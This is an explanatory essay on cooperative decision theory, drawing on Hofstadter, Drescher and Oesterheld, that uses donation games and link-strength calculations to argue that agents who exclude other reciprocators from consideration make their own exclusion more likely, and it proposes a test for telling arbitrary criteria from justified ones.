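# Narrow and broad criteria for whose interests to respect in cooperative decision theory

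## Why an agent with its own goals might respect the interests of others

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and what it believes. Some of its best-known puzzles concern cooperation between agents who care nothing for one another. Several decision theorists argue that such an agent can better achieve its own goals by giving something up so that another can gain, even if the other will never find out, because its choice is correlated with the choices of agents who reason as it does. An agent that accepts this argument must then decide whose interests to count, and the rule it uses is its *beneficiary criterion*. A *narrow criterion* leaves out some beings who could take part in reciprocity, while a *broad criterion* includes every being who could. The two most important works for choosing between them are Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006),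 a computer scientist's book about choice and ethics in a deterministic universe, and Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), a long paper that owes a good deal to Drescher's book.

An agent respects another's interest when it counts the other's loss against an option, even if doing so sets back its own goals. Suppose a landowner wants to drain a marsh, but the farm below would lose its water. She respects the farmer's interest if she counts that loss against her plan, whether or not she likes the farmer. Oesterheld distinguishes having other people's welfare among one's goals from benefiting them for some other reason, and the argument from correlation gives only a reason of the second kind. An agent's own goals need not be selfish. An agent who wants only to reduce suffering in the world still has different goals from one who wants more art,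 and each can gain if the other accommodates its aims.

### Causal and correlational reciprocity

The familiar reason to help a stranger is that helping will cause you to be helped in return, which is called *causal reciprocity*. It works best between parties who meet repeatedly, and its best-known strategy is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. One weakness, Oesterheld points out, is that people can reward only the behaviour they observe, so an agent has no causal reason to help in secret or to perform a favour it can fake convincingly.

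In *correlational reciprocity*, an agent helps others because its choice is correlated with, but does not cause, similar choices by similar agents, some of whom can help it. No one needs to observe the agent's choice for this to work. An agent whose choices are correlated with others' in this way is a *reciprocator*. A reciprocator gains nothing by pretending to cooperate. If it talks warmly about cooperation but does as little as it can get away with, its behavior is evidence that similar agents tend to do the same.

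### The donation game

A game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried on his friends and colleagues, and described in *Scientific American* in 1983, illustrates the idea. In Oesterheld's simplified version, twenty people receive the same letter from Hofstadter. Each must reply with C for cooperate or D for defect, without talking to the others. Choosing C pays every other player $2, while choosing D pays the sender $5. The game is played once, and each player cares only about her own bank balance. Hofstadter tells the players that he picked them because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

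| | The other 19 all cooperate | The other 19 all defect |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | $38 | $0 |
| The player defects | $43 | $5 |

If *k* of the others cooperate, a player receives 2*k* dollars for cooperating and 2*k* + 5 for defecting. Defecting pays $5 more whatever *k* is, so game theorists say it dominates. But if all twenty players follow this reasoning, they get $5 each, when they could have had $38 each by all cooperating.

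Suppose that the other nineteen players are atom-for-atom copies of the player, deciding in identical surroundings by a deterministic process. Defection still dominates in the technical sense, but two of the four cells in the table can no longer occur, because all the copies must send the same letter. The player is effectively choosing between $38 and $5. Small differences between the copies barely change this. One might have lost a childhood memory, another might be better at basketball, and a third might have received the letter in Arial instead of Times New Roman. The more the players differ in ways that affect their reasoning, the weaker the evidence one player's choice provides about the others' choices, but it still provides some.

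Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds *superrationality*. The "super" refers to inclusiveness, as in "superorganism", rather than to unusual cleverness. On this view, similar reasoners should each choose as if choosing for all of them. To show that this requires no magic, he compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. No child chooses the answer, and a child who carefully works it out to be 39 can expect her competent classmates to get 39 too. Hofstadter based his argument on the players' shared rationality. Oesterheld prefers to base it on the similarity of their decision procedures, partly because outside a thought experiment there is no guarantee that everyone is rational.

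### How strong the link has to be

Most agents are nobody's copy, so a usable version of the argument has to say how much likeness is enough. Define the *link strength*, *q*, as how much likelier another agent is to help if I help than if I do not:

*q* = P(C|C) − P(C|D)

Here P(C|C) is the probability that the other agent cooperates given that I do, and P(C|D) the probability that it cooperates given that I defect. Oesterheld works through the case of two agents who move at the same time. Each can give the other a benefit *b*, or keep a smaller reward *c* for itself. An agent that helps can expect P(C|C) × *b*. One that keeps the reward can expect P(C|D) × *b* + *c*, because the other may help it anyway. Helping is therefore the better bet when

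P(C|C) × *b* > P(C|D) × *b* + *c*,

and moving the terms in *b* to one side leaves *qb* > *c*. With perfect correlation *q* is 1, and an agent should help whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. With no correlation *q* is 0 and the argument gives no reason to help at all. In between, the bar rises as the link weakens. Oesterheld's own example has two agents who are each 80 per cent likely to do whatever the other does. Then P(C|C) is 0.8 and P(C|D) is 0.2, which makes *q* 0.6, and the benefit has to exceed five thirds of the cost.

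If *q* stays at 0.6, *b* is 5 and *c* is 2, an agent that helps expects 0.8 × 5 = 4, and an agent that declines expects 0.2 × 5 + 2 = 3. The difference is 1, which equals *qb* − *c*. With these values of *b* and *c*, helping is better as long as the strength of the link, *q*, is above 0.4.

*q* measures what an agent should believe while its own choice is still open, and a long record of past choices may not reveal it. For example, two identical machines that always print the same letter show no statistical correlation, since neither output ever varies, yet someone who does not know the letter learns both outputs by reading one. *q* also depends on the reasons behind a choice. Oesterheld observes that an agent who acts purely for some reason learns nothing from this about others who do not know or care about that reason. Someone who cooperates on superrational grounds with nineteen people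 who make fun of superrationality should not expect them to cooperate in return, however much they resemble her in other ways.

Weak correlations can still justify cooperation if enough agents are correlated. In the donation game, a cooperator gives up $5 and can hope for $2 from each of nineteen others, so if every correlation has the same strength *q*, a cooperator can expect to gain once *q* exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. Oesterheld's argument relies heavily on this. He considers a universe, or set of universes, large enough to contain enormous numbers of agents, and supposes that most do not correlate with us at all. If a billion do, and our cooperation raises each one's probability of cooperating by 1 percentage point, we can expect ten million more cooperators. Agents who take the benefits and give nothing back do not change this calculation, because they would have given nothing whether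 or not we cooperated.

### Drescher's subjunctive reciprocity

Drescher approaches cooperation through a question about free will. The talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) describes a choice as a kind of computation in which an agent works out what would be the case if it took each possible action, then takes the one whose result it prefers. The choice is real even if the future is fixed. Tom Clark's 2006 review of Drescher's book *Good and Real* quotes its comparison with a motor, which really exerts force even if the laws of physics determined long ago that it would.

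An agent therefore needs to understand what would be the case if it acted in a certain way, and Drescher argues that this includes more than what the action would cause. Suppose that physics is deterministic, and say that a state of the universe has property P if the laws of nature lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. The universe of a billion years ago had P if he raises his right hand now, and lacked P if he keeps it down. His choice does not change the past or causally influence it. Still, if he wanted the ancient universe to have had P, he would be mistaken to keep his hand down on the grounds that the past cannot change.

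Drescher applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. A benefactor offers two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either a million dollars or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before making the offer, the benefactor simulated the chooser very accurately, and put the million in only if the simulated chooser took the opaque box alone. Drescher takes only the opaque box because if he were to choose that way, the million would be there, even though his choice does not cause it to be there.

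He then considers a prisoner's dilemma between two competent players, without the simulation. If both cooperate, they get $99 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who sets out to find the correct answer can reason that her opponent will find the same one, much as she can predict someone's answer to a sum by doing the sum herself. So she cooperates because her opponent would then cooperate too. Clark reports that the book's term for this non-causal link between an action and a desired state of affairs is a "subjunctive means-end relation". According to Oesterheld, Drescher calls cooperation based on this link *subjunctive reciprocity*.

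The argument matters more when it extends beyond two players. In many situations, Drescher says, the person I can help is not the person who can help me. My decision about whether to help her may instead mirror a third party's decision about whether to help me. This supports a policy of acting as one would want similarly placed agents to act. Drescher notes the resemblance to the Golden Rule and to Kant's categorical imperative, and Clark reads the book as grounding both in enlightened self-interest. Oesterheld thinks the argument does not deliver the derivation of an "ought" from an "is" that Drescher had promised, because the agent starts with goals and finds an unexpected means to them. He compares such an agent to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who would do well to live as a devout Catholic.

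### Whether correlation gives a reason to act

Causal decision theorists reject all of this because they think an agent should weigh only what its action causes. In the donation game, a player's letter does not change what the other nineteen do. Sidney Nagel, one of Hofstadter's original players, lost sleep over the problem and wanted to cooperate, but he defected because he could find no way around the fact that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". The position has strong support among philosophers. In a survey by Bourget and Chalmers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

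Acting on correlations can also look foolish. In an example Oesterheld takes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, because a gene both causes the abscesses and makes its carriers more likely to chew gum. The gum itself is protective. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Someone who avoids gum because chewing it is correlated with having the gene therefore increases her risk of death.

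An evidential decision theorist judges an action by what she should expect to be true given that she performs it. In the donation game, she should expect more cooperators if she cooperates, and she counts that in favour of cooperating. Oesterheld gives two reasons to think she doesn't also have to refuse the gum. First, the gene affects her from outside her deliberation, whereas similar agents are linked through the deliberation itself, just as two calculators running the same program must show the same result. Under some decision theories, the link between similar agents matters and the gene does not. Second, if the gene works by giving people a craving, someone who decides by studying the mortality table learns little about her genes from her decision.

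Scott Buresh, another of Hofstadter's players, assumed that everybody was going through the same mental process as he was. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he concluded that about a third of the players would cooperate. He calculated that he would then earn roughly three times as much by defecting, so he defected. He had used his own state of mind as evidence about the others until the last step, when he treated their choices as settled while he made his own. Causal decision theorists think this last step was correct, while evidential decision theorists think it was a mistake, because a person who takes himself to be typical should expect the others to take the same step.

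Drescher points out that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem leave much richer than people who take two. The usual reply is that the benefactor has rigged the situation to reward irrationality, like an examiner who gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher answers that the exam candidate doesn't know about the rigging, while the person in Newcomb's problem has been told how the benefactor filled the boxes and can take that into account.

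Causal decision theory also supports cooperation in some cases. If a causal decision theorist learns that she will be copied overnight and will play the donation game against the copies tomorrow, she will want to commit this evening to cooperating, because a commitment made now will cause the copies to cooperate. Oesterheld points out that this reasoning covers only agents who come into being after the commitment. It excludes agents who already resemble her, and these include nearly all the strangers whose help she might want.

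The evidentialist faces a different difficulty. Suppose a postal worker who has predicted players' replies very accurately reads a player's card on its way to Hofstadter and tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so *q* falls to about zero and she has no evidential reason to cooperate. If every player hears such a forecast, nearly all defect, and the forecast comes true. An *updateless* agent avoids this problem by following the policy it would have chosen before it learned its own position. It cooperates because, before the forecast, cooperating regardless of the news was the better policy.

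No experiment can settle which decision theory is right. Oesterheld quotes Yudkowsky's point that the rival theories agree about what follows the action an agent takes and disagree only about what would have followed the actions it did not take. If a player cooperates with her copy and wins, the causal theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway. Experiments can show how people behave, but the results are mixed. In Hofstadter's trial, fourteen people defected and six cooperated, and at least two of the six had reasons other than correlation with the other players. One flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Yet in prisoner's dilemma experiments that Oesterheld attributes to Shafir and Tversky, 97 per cent of players defected when they learned that the other side had defected, 84 per cent when they learned that it had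 cooperated, and only 63 per cent when they did not know. Correlational reasoning would produce that pattern, since a player's own choice is evidence about the other side's choice only while the latter is unknown. But the standard explanation is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that people have strong intuitions of this sort in daily life.

The replies to the causal theorist are most convincing when the agents are nearly identical, and they weaken as *q* shrinks. Drescher admits that it is an open question whether enough of a link remains between people of limited rationality, and that he has no precise theory of the "would be-if" relation his argument depends on. Oesterheld is willing to work with weak links, but he thinks that dealings between people on Earth involve too few agents and too much ordinary cause and effect for correlation to matter much, so he looks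 to a far larger universe.

### From the game to the world

Suppose that the replies succeed, and that a strong enough link does give an agent a reason to help. The agent then knows what to do in the donation game, but only because Hofstadter drew up the list of twenty names and decided that a letter C would benefit everyone on it. Outside the game there is no such list, so an agent that has resolved to respect others' interests has to decide whose interests to count. It might count its neighbours, its species, whoever can help it in return, anything that can reason about the problem, or everything that exists. Its choice will also be correlated with the choices of similar agents, some of whom are deciding whether to count it. The agent has to work out which beneficiary criterion would best serve the goals it started with.

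## How excluding others makes one's own exclusion more likely

Oesterheld thinks an agent that excludes others makes its own exclusion more likely, because of the same correlation between agents' decisions that gave it a reason to cooperate. This counts against a narrow criterion, even though such a criterion lets the agent keep more for its own goals by not helping beings who take a lot of resources to help or who can never help it. The argument has four steps.

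1. An agent that respects others' interests must follow some rule about whose interests count, and adopting that rule is itself a choice, which it makes for reasons.
2. Agents who reason in similar ways face the same choice, so what the agent chooses is evidence about what they choose.
3. If the agent leaves some beings out because this serves its own goals, then similar agents are likelier to leave out whoever it suits *them* to leave out. For some of them, that will include the first agent.
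4. The agent must therefore set what it saves by excluding others against the respect it should expect to lose.

This argument does not involve retaliation. The beings an agent excludes may never learn of their exclusion, and the agents who exclude that agent in turn may not know those beings.

Oesterheld illustrates the third step with Dennis, who is playing a donation game with people who think as he does. Dennis reasons that if his reasoning settles what everyone does, he could choose the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", which would suit him perfectly. But each of the other players wants to do well themselves, so Dana, who reasons in the same way, will arrive at "cooperate, unless your name is Dana". If all twenty players make an exception for themselves, nobody cooperates and each gets $5.

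In a simpler case, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. Later Bob hurts his left arm. Anyone who watched Anna will expect Bob to bandage his left arm, not his right arm or Anna's. The reason for the act carries over from Anna to Bob, restated from Bob's position. Similarly, an agent that thinks "I will leave out those who are no use to me" should expect similar agents to leave out those who are no use to *them*.

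Oesterheld would exclude only agents who do not cooperate on correlational grounds at all, because every reciprocator knows that this rule will never apply to itself. Any stricter limit seems risky to him because it would give us reason to fear that others will exclude us, and he cites page 290 of Drescher's *Good and Real* in support. Even looking for rules that benefit oneself at the expense of other reciprocators is a bad sign, because it gives one reason to believe that others are looking for them too.

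Agents that exclude others for one reason may themselves be excluded for a different one. Oesterheld suspects that most agents who care about distant places have goals that roughly add up across places, so that a good deed in one place counts for as much whatever happens elsewhere. Other agents might have goals that don't add up this way, such as wanting a certain discovery to be made at least once, somewhere, and gaining nothing from a second. Serving that goal takes coordination, because otherwise everyone may attempt the discovery or no one may. The majority could avoid this trouble by ignoring such goals, but Oesterheld warns that other agents would then be more likely to exclude the majority "in other ways". Since the majority has no such goals, others could hardly exclude it on that ground, but they might find it inconvenient for some other reason.

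### Helping those who cannot help you

One narrow criterion counts only those who can return the favour. Causal reciprocity requires something like this, but Drescher pointed out that correlational reciprocity does not. Two variants of the donation game from Oesterheld show why.

In the *donation circle*, each of six players has a successor, and the sixth player's successor is the first. A player who answers C gives her successor $5, and a player who answers D keeps $2. The other rules are the same as in the original game. If everyone cooperates, each gets $5, and if everyone defects, each gets $2. A player's successor cannot help her directly, because the successor's answer benefits the next player in the circle. But a player's decision about her successor mirrors her predecessor's decision about her. The condition for helping is therefore the same as for two agents who can help each other,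 *qb* > *c*. With these payoffs, *q* must exceed 0.4.

If the players repeat the game many times and each can see what her predecessor did, causal reciprocity may also work. All six can play tit for tat, each treating her successor as her predecessor treated her, and then none gains by switching strategy. But a player's generosity has to pass through the other five before it returns to her, and a single unresponsive player can break the chain. Suppose each player has a 90 per cent chance of passing on the treatment she receives and otherwise ignores it. In a circle of six, the chance that a favour returns is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so a player who gives up $2 can expect $2.95 back. In a circle of ten, the chance falls to 39 per cent and the expected return to $1.94, which is less than she gave up. The correlational reason does not weaken as the circle grows, because it depends only on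 how closely a player's reasoning resembles her predecessor's.

In the *donation ladder*, the players are on a long list that does not loop round, and again each can give $5 to the next person or keep $2. The first player has nobody above her, and the last player's letter benefits no one. No player knows her own position. Tit for tat is useless here however often they play, because nothing a player does can affect the people above her. But she almost certainly has a predecessor, who is in much the same situation and will probably make the same choice. If the two are certain to choose alike, she can expect nearly $5 if she helps and $2 if she refuses.

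The chance of being first on the list matters little unless the list is very short. With *N* players, a player who has no idea where she stands has a predecessor with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, so helping is worth

*qb* × (*N* − 1)/*N* − *c*

more to her than refusing. If *q* is 0.6 and there are 100 players, this comes to 97 cents. Even with four players it comes to 25 cents. The calculation depends on her ignorance, since a player who knew that she was first would have no predecessor to hope for.

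A player who counted only those able to repay her would refuse to help anyone on the ladder. This criterion looks prudent to each player when she considers those below her, but her predecessor, reasoning in the same way, would refuse to help her because she can't repay him. Everyone would end up with $2.

Oesterheld finds the same structure within a single life, and refers to Drescher's discussion of it. A person who cares only about her present experience can still make things easier for her future selves, who can never repay her. If she does, it is more likely that her past selves did the same for her. The ladder also has a branching version, the *donation tree*, in which a player who cooperates gives $2 each to at least three people further down the list, and a player who refuses keeps $5. If each cooperator helps exactly three people, she gives away $6 in total, so on a long list players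 who all cooperate average a little under $6 each instead of $5. Because this gain is small, cooperation pays only if *q* is above 5/6, or about 0.83. But a player does not need to know who her beneficiaries are, or to have as many benefactors as beneficiaries.

### Weaker civilisations and ignorant ones

Oesterheld applies the ladder to a science-fiction case, *Intergalactic relations*. Many civilisations have evolved along similar lines but at different times, so some are far more powerful than others. Most hide to some extent, and none knows which is the strongest. Your civilisation finds another that has not yet harnessed the energy of its star and still suffers from diseases that your machines could cure at once. Your advisers point to its weak defences and urge you to destroy it and take its resources.

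If only causal effects matter, the advice may be sound, because the weaker civilisation has nothing to offer and cannot retaliate. But your civilisation may also be the weaker party in another encounter. If you decide that strength entitles you to take what you want, your decision is evidence that stronger civilisations that think similarly will decide the same about you. Oesterheld concludes that you have good reason to ignore the advisers if the correlation between your decision and theirs is strong enough.

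Suppose, using invented numbers, that your civilisation values its own survival at 100 units and a weaker civilisation's resources at 5, that there is a one in five chance that a stronger civilisation will find you, and that *q* is 0.6. Sparing the weaker civilisation lowers your estimate of the chance that someone will destroy you by 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. This is worth 12 units, more than the 5 you give up. Sparing it is no longer worthwhile if the chance of meeting a stronger civilisation is below one in twelve. Meeting a single primitive neighbour gives you little reason to think the chance is that low, because it shows only that your civilisation is not the weakest. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest would not have this reason to spare others.

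In *Simple-world ignorance*, the advantage is knowledge. Oesterheld imagines a multiverse whose universes have many different laws of physics. Some are very simple, like Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, and others are far more complicated. The inhabitants of a complicated universe have some reason to believe in the multiverse, because describing a collection of many universes can take fewer words than spelling out the laws of one complicated universe. The laws of a simple universe may take fewer words to describe than the multiverse, so its inhabitants may conclude that theirs is the only universe. They accept the argument for correlational cooperation but apply it only to each other. Should the inhabitants of the complicated universes, whose values are quite different, promote the values of people who don't suspect that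 they exist?

This case is harder than that of the weaker civilisation because the people in the simple universes exclude people who might help them. But they do so out of ignorance, not to gain an advantage. They also cooperate with each other on correlational grounds, so the one exclusion Oesterheld allows does not cover them. He thinks the better-informed should help them. Doing so makes the better-informed more likely to receive help from agents they cannot help in return, including agents whose values they know nothing about.

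This argument works only if some agents know of the people in the complicated universes without those people knowing of them. Oesterheld thinks such agents may well exist. Some agents might live in regions where life looks much rarer than it is, while others easily discover their neighbours. An agent might also work out from physics that other agents exist without being able to infer what a particular group of them wants. Oesterheld doesn't estimate how common these situations are, so the argument is strongest as a warning against assuming that we know about everyone who knows about us.

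### An example with ten kinds of agent

The disadvantage of a narrow criterion is easiest to see on a ladder with more than one kind of agent. Suppose ten equally common kinds are arranged in random order, and each agent can see which kind its successor belongs to. If an agent helps its successor, the successor gains 5 and the helper loses 2. The ladder is so long that the chance of being first can be ignored. Each other agent has a 0.6 chance of reasoning exactly as this one does, and otherwise decides on unrelated grounds, so the link strength *q* is 0.6 whichever rule the agent is considering.

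An agent that helps any successor always gives up 2. The probability that its predecessor helps it also rises by 0.6, which is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the rule is worth 3 − 2 = 1 compared with helping nobody. An agent that helps only its own kind meets a successor of that kind one time in ten, so it gives up 0.2 on average. Its predecessor is also of its own kind only one time in ten, so the gain shrinks to 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the narrow rule is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

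An intermediate rule might have each kind help itself and four others, arranged so that each kind also receives help from five.

| Number of kinds each agent helps | Average cost | Expected gain from others | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own kind only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Five kinds | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| All ten kinds | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

If each agent helps *m* of the ten kinds, the net value is (*m*/10) × (*qb* − *c*), and each kind added to the list raises it by 0.1. If the link were too weak, with *q* at 0.3 for example, *qb* would be 1.5. That is less than *c*, which is 2, so every added kind would make the agent worse off, and it would do best to help nobody, not even its own kind. In this example, a rule that helps only some kinds is never the best one.

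That result depends on the assumption that *q* is the same within a kind as between kinds. If agents reason more like their own kind than like other kinds, helping an agent of another kind is worth less than helping one of the same kind. The assumption is more plausible if "kind" means what an agent wants than if it means how the agent thinks. Oesterheld argues that decision theories are about how to achieve goals, whatever those goals are, so agents with very different values can use the same one. He mentions Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter for decisions but have significantly different values. He expects values and ways of deciding to correlate somewhat in practice, but doubts that the correlation is strong enough to undermine cooperation.

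### Do agents draw boundaries alike?

The example assumes that choices of criterion correlate as strongly as choices about whether to help, which may not be true. Let *r* be the increase in the probability that another agent switches from helping everyone to helping only its own kind if this agent does so. By switching, the agent stops helping nine successors in ten and saves 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but it should expect to lose *r* × 0.9 × 5 = 4.5*r*. If *r* is 0.6, the loss is 2.7 and switching is a mistake. If *r* is 0.3, the loss is 1.35 and the agent gains 0.45 overall. Switching breaks even at *r* = 0.4. The case against excluding others therefore requires similar agents to make sufficiently correlated choices about whom to help, as well as about whether to help.

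Choices about whose interests to respect may not correlate as simply as moves in a donation game. The game has two labelled moves, whereas a beneficiary criterion can take countless forms and an agent can describe the same one in several ways. Imagine a land-dwelling civilisation that refuses to count the interests of sea-dwellers. Its choice may be evidence that other land-dwellers ignore sea-dwellers, which would not harm it. But it may instead be evidence that civilisations ignore those who look unlike them, or anyone who has something they want, and either of those could harm it a great deal. Oesterheld admits that the general principles by which decisions correlate are hard to pin down, and suspects that they can't be stated simply. He compares the problem to finding the maxim behind an action, as Kant's categorical imperative requires, which nobody seems to know how to do precisely.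 He expects the correlations to follow from a full theory of inference and decision, but there is no agreed theory yet.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, which replies to objections to what Oesterheld called multiverse-wide superrationality, discusses the closely related worry that real agents face very different options and may not even agree on what counts as doing nothing. It mentions unpublished work arguing that these differences are severe enough to make the idea irrelevant. It replies that agents can coordinate on a commitment, which is more abstract than a particular act, to do their best from now on for the combined goals of everyone with whom they cooperate in this way. If many agents find this commitment natural, can really make it, and are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make it, then it does not matter that they will carry it out by different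 means. The paper offers these conditions as grounds for optimism but does not claim to have established them.

Even if the conditions hold, the commitment solves only part of the problem, because "everyone with whom they cooperate" leaves the boundary open. Two agents could sincerely make the same commitment while one counts a thousand kinds of agent as partners and the other counts ten. A defender of the argument can reply that the choice of boundary also has an abstract form, in which an agent includes either every reciprocator or only those it finds advantageous to include. Agents in any position face much the same choice. The land-dwellers may cite fins and gills, but if they would have counted the sea-dwellers had there been no oil under the sea, then their reason for excluding them is one that other civilisations can share.

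This reply works against exclusions that an agent adopts for its own advantage, the kind in the third step of the argument, but it is weaker against exclusions that come from habit or distaste. By Oesterheld's own principle, an agent that acts for some reason learns nothing from doing so about agents who do not care about that reason. If the land-dwellers exclude others because they can't bear the sight of fins, their choice may be little evidence about civilisations that have no such feeling. It might still be evidence, though weaker, that other civilisations let their own dislikes decide whom they exclude.

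Oesterheld doubts that an agent could instead get around this problem by arranging to choose the opposite of what everyone else chooses, so that excluding others would be a sign that they will include it. To do this, the agent would apparently have to find out what the others choose, and if its reasoning already resembles theirs, it would have to expect them to try the same thing.

There is also a mathematical limit on how negatively correlated agents' choices can be. If Ann always does the opposite of Ben, and Ben always does the opposite of Cal, then Ann and Cal always do the same thing. More generally, if helping counts as 1 and refusing as 0, each agent's choice has a variance of at most 1/4. Since the variance of the total cannot be negative, the average covariance between pairs among *n* agents is at least −1/(4(*n* − 1)). For ten agents this minimum is about −0.03, while the average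 can be as high as 0.25. A single agent could still be an exception, but Oesterheld thinks it would need some reason to believe it was special.

Large numbers do not remove the doubt about boundaries. Many weak links can together support cooperation, and *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* distinguishes two kinds of weak link. An agent's choice might be certain to shift each other agent's choice slightly, or it might have a small chance of deciding what each of them does. Either way, the total effect is large and fairly reliable if the links are somewhat independent of one another. The exception is an agent that thinks it probably influences nobody but has a small chance of influencing everybody. The paper considers this view unlikely for anyone who is not already very confident in causal decision theory.

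Doubts about whether choices of criterion correlate may be all-or-nothing in this way for another reason. They concern how reasoning about boundaries works in general, so the answer could be much the same for every agent. Someone who thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0 should act as though it were 0.3, however many agents there are. With the numbers in the example, she should then help only her own kind. If the benefit were 10 instead of 5, with the cost still at 2, the break-even point would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and she should help everyone.

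### The price of an exclusion

The argument therefore gives an agent a reason not to exclude others, but that reason can be outweighed. Excluding someone saves the cost *c* of helping them, but for each agent that excludes it as a result, the excluder loses the benefit *b*, weighted by how closely that agent's choices follow its own. Sometimes the saving is larger than the loss. Suppose that on the ladder *c* is 4 instead of 2 for one successor in ten, and that any agent may turn out to be one of these successors. Helping such a successor brings an expected return of 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is less than the cost. An agent can therefore expect to do better by not helping these successors, even after accounting for the times when its predecessor doesn't help it for the same reason. But if every agent did this, they would all be worse off on average, because each would lose help worth 5 for every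 cost of 4 that it saved.

Two exclusions that benefit an agent equally can also differ in how much the agent loses by them. A reciprocator that refuses to help agents who never cooperate on correlational grounds loses nothing when other reciprocators adopt the same rule. But if it refuses to help agents weaker than itself and others do the same, all the stronger reciprocators stop respecting its interests. The loss depends on where the agent would stand if others acted on the same reason, so the agent has to know its real reason for excluding others to work out what it would lose.

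## How to tell an arbitrary criterion from a justified one

Every beneficiary criterion excludes something, such as rocks, so exclusion alone is not a fault. An agent should consider what happens when similar agents reason as it did. An exclusion is *arbitrary* if other reciprocators, each reasoning the same way from its own position, would end up denying one another respect. It is *justified* if they could all reason that way without any of them losing respect. An arbitrary exclusion may still benefit the agent if it saves more by ignoring the excluded interests than it loses when other reciprocators deny it respect.

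A criterion can be justified in the sense used here and still be morally wrong, because a criterion that serves the goals of everyone who adopts it can be as wicked as those goals. Oesterheld imagines a donation game among twenty pure sadists in which the payoffs are hours in which to torture a slave rather than dollars. If their choices are correlated strongly enough, each sadist best serves his own goals by cooperating. This results in more torture, so the moral choice would be to defect.

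### Naming a group and referring to oneself

Suppose that humans and Martians are equally common on a long donation ladder, in random order, and that each player can see whether the next one is human or Martian. As before, help is worth 5 to the successor and costs the helper 2. A human considers three rules. "Respect everyone" covers everyone on the ladder. "Respect humans" benefits the same group whoever follows it. The beneficiaries of "Respect my own kind" depend on who follows it: humans if the follower is human, Martians if the follower is Martian. These invented numbers give the following average results.

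| Rule that every player follows | Net gain per human | Net gain per Martian |
|---|---|---|
| Respect everyone | 3 | 3 |
| Respect humans | 4 | −1 |
| Respect my own kind | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The human would do best if everyone respected humans, because every predecessor would help her and she would have to help only half of her possible successors. But she favours this rule because she is human, and a Martian who reasons the same way will choose "respect Martians". The result is the third row of the table, even though neither of them had "my own kind" in mind. The human can therefore expect 1.5 from this reasoning instead of the 4 she would get if everyone respected humans. She would do better if everyone respected everyone, which would give her 3. Dennis's rule, "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", fails for the same reason.

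The wording of a rule does not determine whether it is arbitrary. In the donation circle, "help my successor" refers to its user, yet if all six players follow it, everyone gets help. A rule can also name a group and be justified, as another of Oesterheld's games shows. Twenty players may each send in a letter, and those who do so win a billion dollars if exactly five letters arrive. If the players cannot tell themselves apart, their best strategy is for each to send a letter with probability one in four. This gives a 20 per cent chance that exactly five letters arrive, and each player a 5 per cent chance of winning.

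Now suppose that each invitation has a number from 1 to 20 on the back. Before looking, the players can all resolve to write only if their number is between 1 and 5. This rule leaves fifteen of them with nothing, but each player had a 25 per cent chance of winning when she adopted it, and her reasons for adopting it did not depend on her number. A player who sees a 12 and then decides that 12 to 16 is the natural choice has the same problem as the human who wants everyone to respect humans.

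### A test for arbitrariness

Since the same words can express a justified rule or an arbitrary one, a test has to look at the reasoning behind the rule.

1. Find the reasoning that selects the criterion, including what the agent hopes to gain from it.
2. Let every similar agent run that reasoning from its own position, with its own species, home, goals and abilities.
3. See whom the resulting criteria leave out. If they leave out reciprocators, the exclusion is arbitrary, and the agent should expect to lose some respect by it.

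If a human respects only humans' interests because humans are her own kind, the same reasoning leads every other species to leave her out. She might instead respect only humans' interests because she believes that nobody else can reason about cooperation. Other agents who reason this way will respect the interests of whoever they believe has that ability, so no reciprocator loses out unless someone is wrong about who has it. Species is then only a rough sign of the ability, and she should stop relying on it when she meets a Martian who can reason about cooperation.

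If agents use the criterion "They come from my planet", the inhabitants of each planet respect only one another. If they use "They live nearby, so I can help them easily", agents everywhere help whoever is easy for them to help, and most agents have neighbours who can help them. Distance can justify doing less for someone, but not ignoring a serious loss that one's own actions would cause them.

*Shared values.* Oesterheld describes an agent that wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can advance its own goal by 1 unit, or the goals of agents elsewhere, who also care about other things, by 100. Another agent cares mainly about art and lives in a world already full of interesting things but also of misery, which it could relieve while giving up little of what it wants. If each counts only those who share its values, both make small gains and miss much larger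 ones. This criterion also removes most of the point of cooperating, because an agent already helps those who share its goals when it pursues its own, except where those goals require agents to coordinate.

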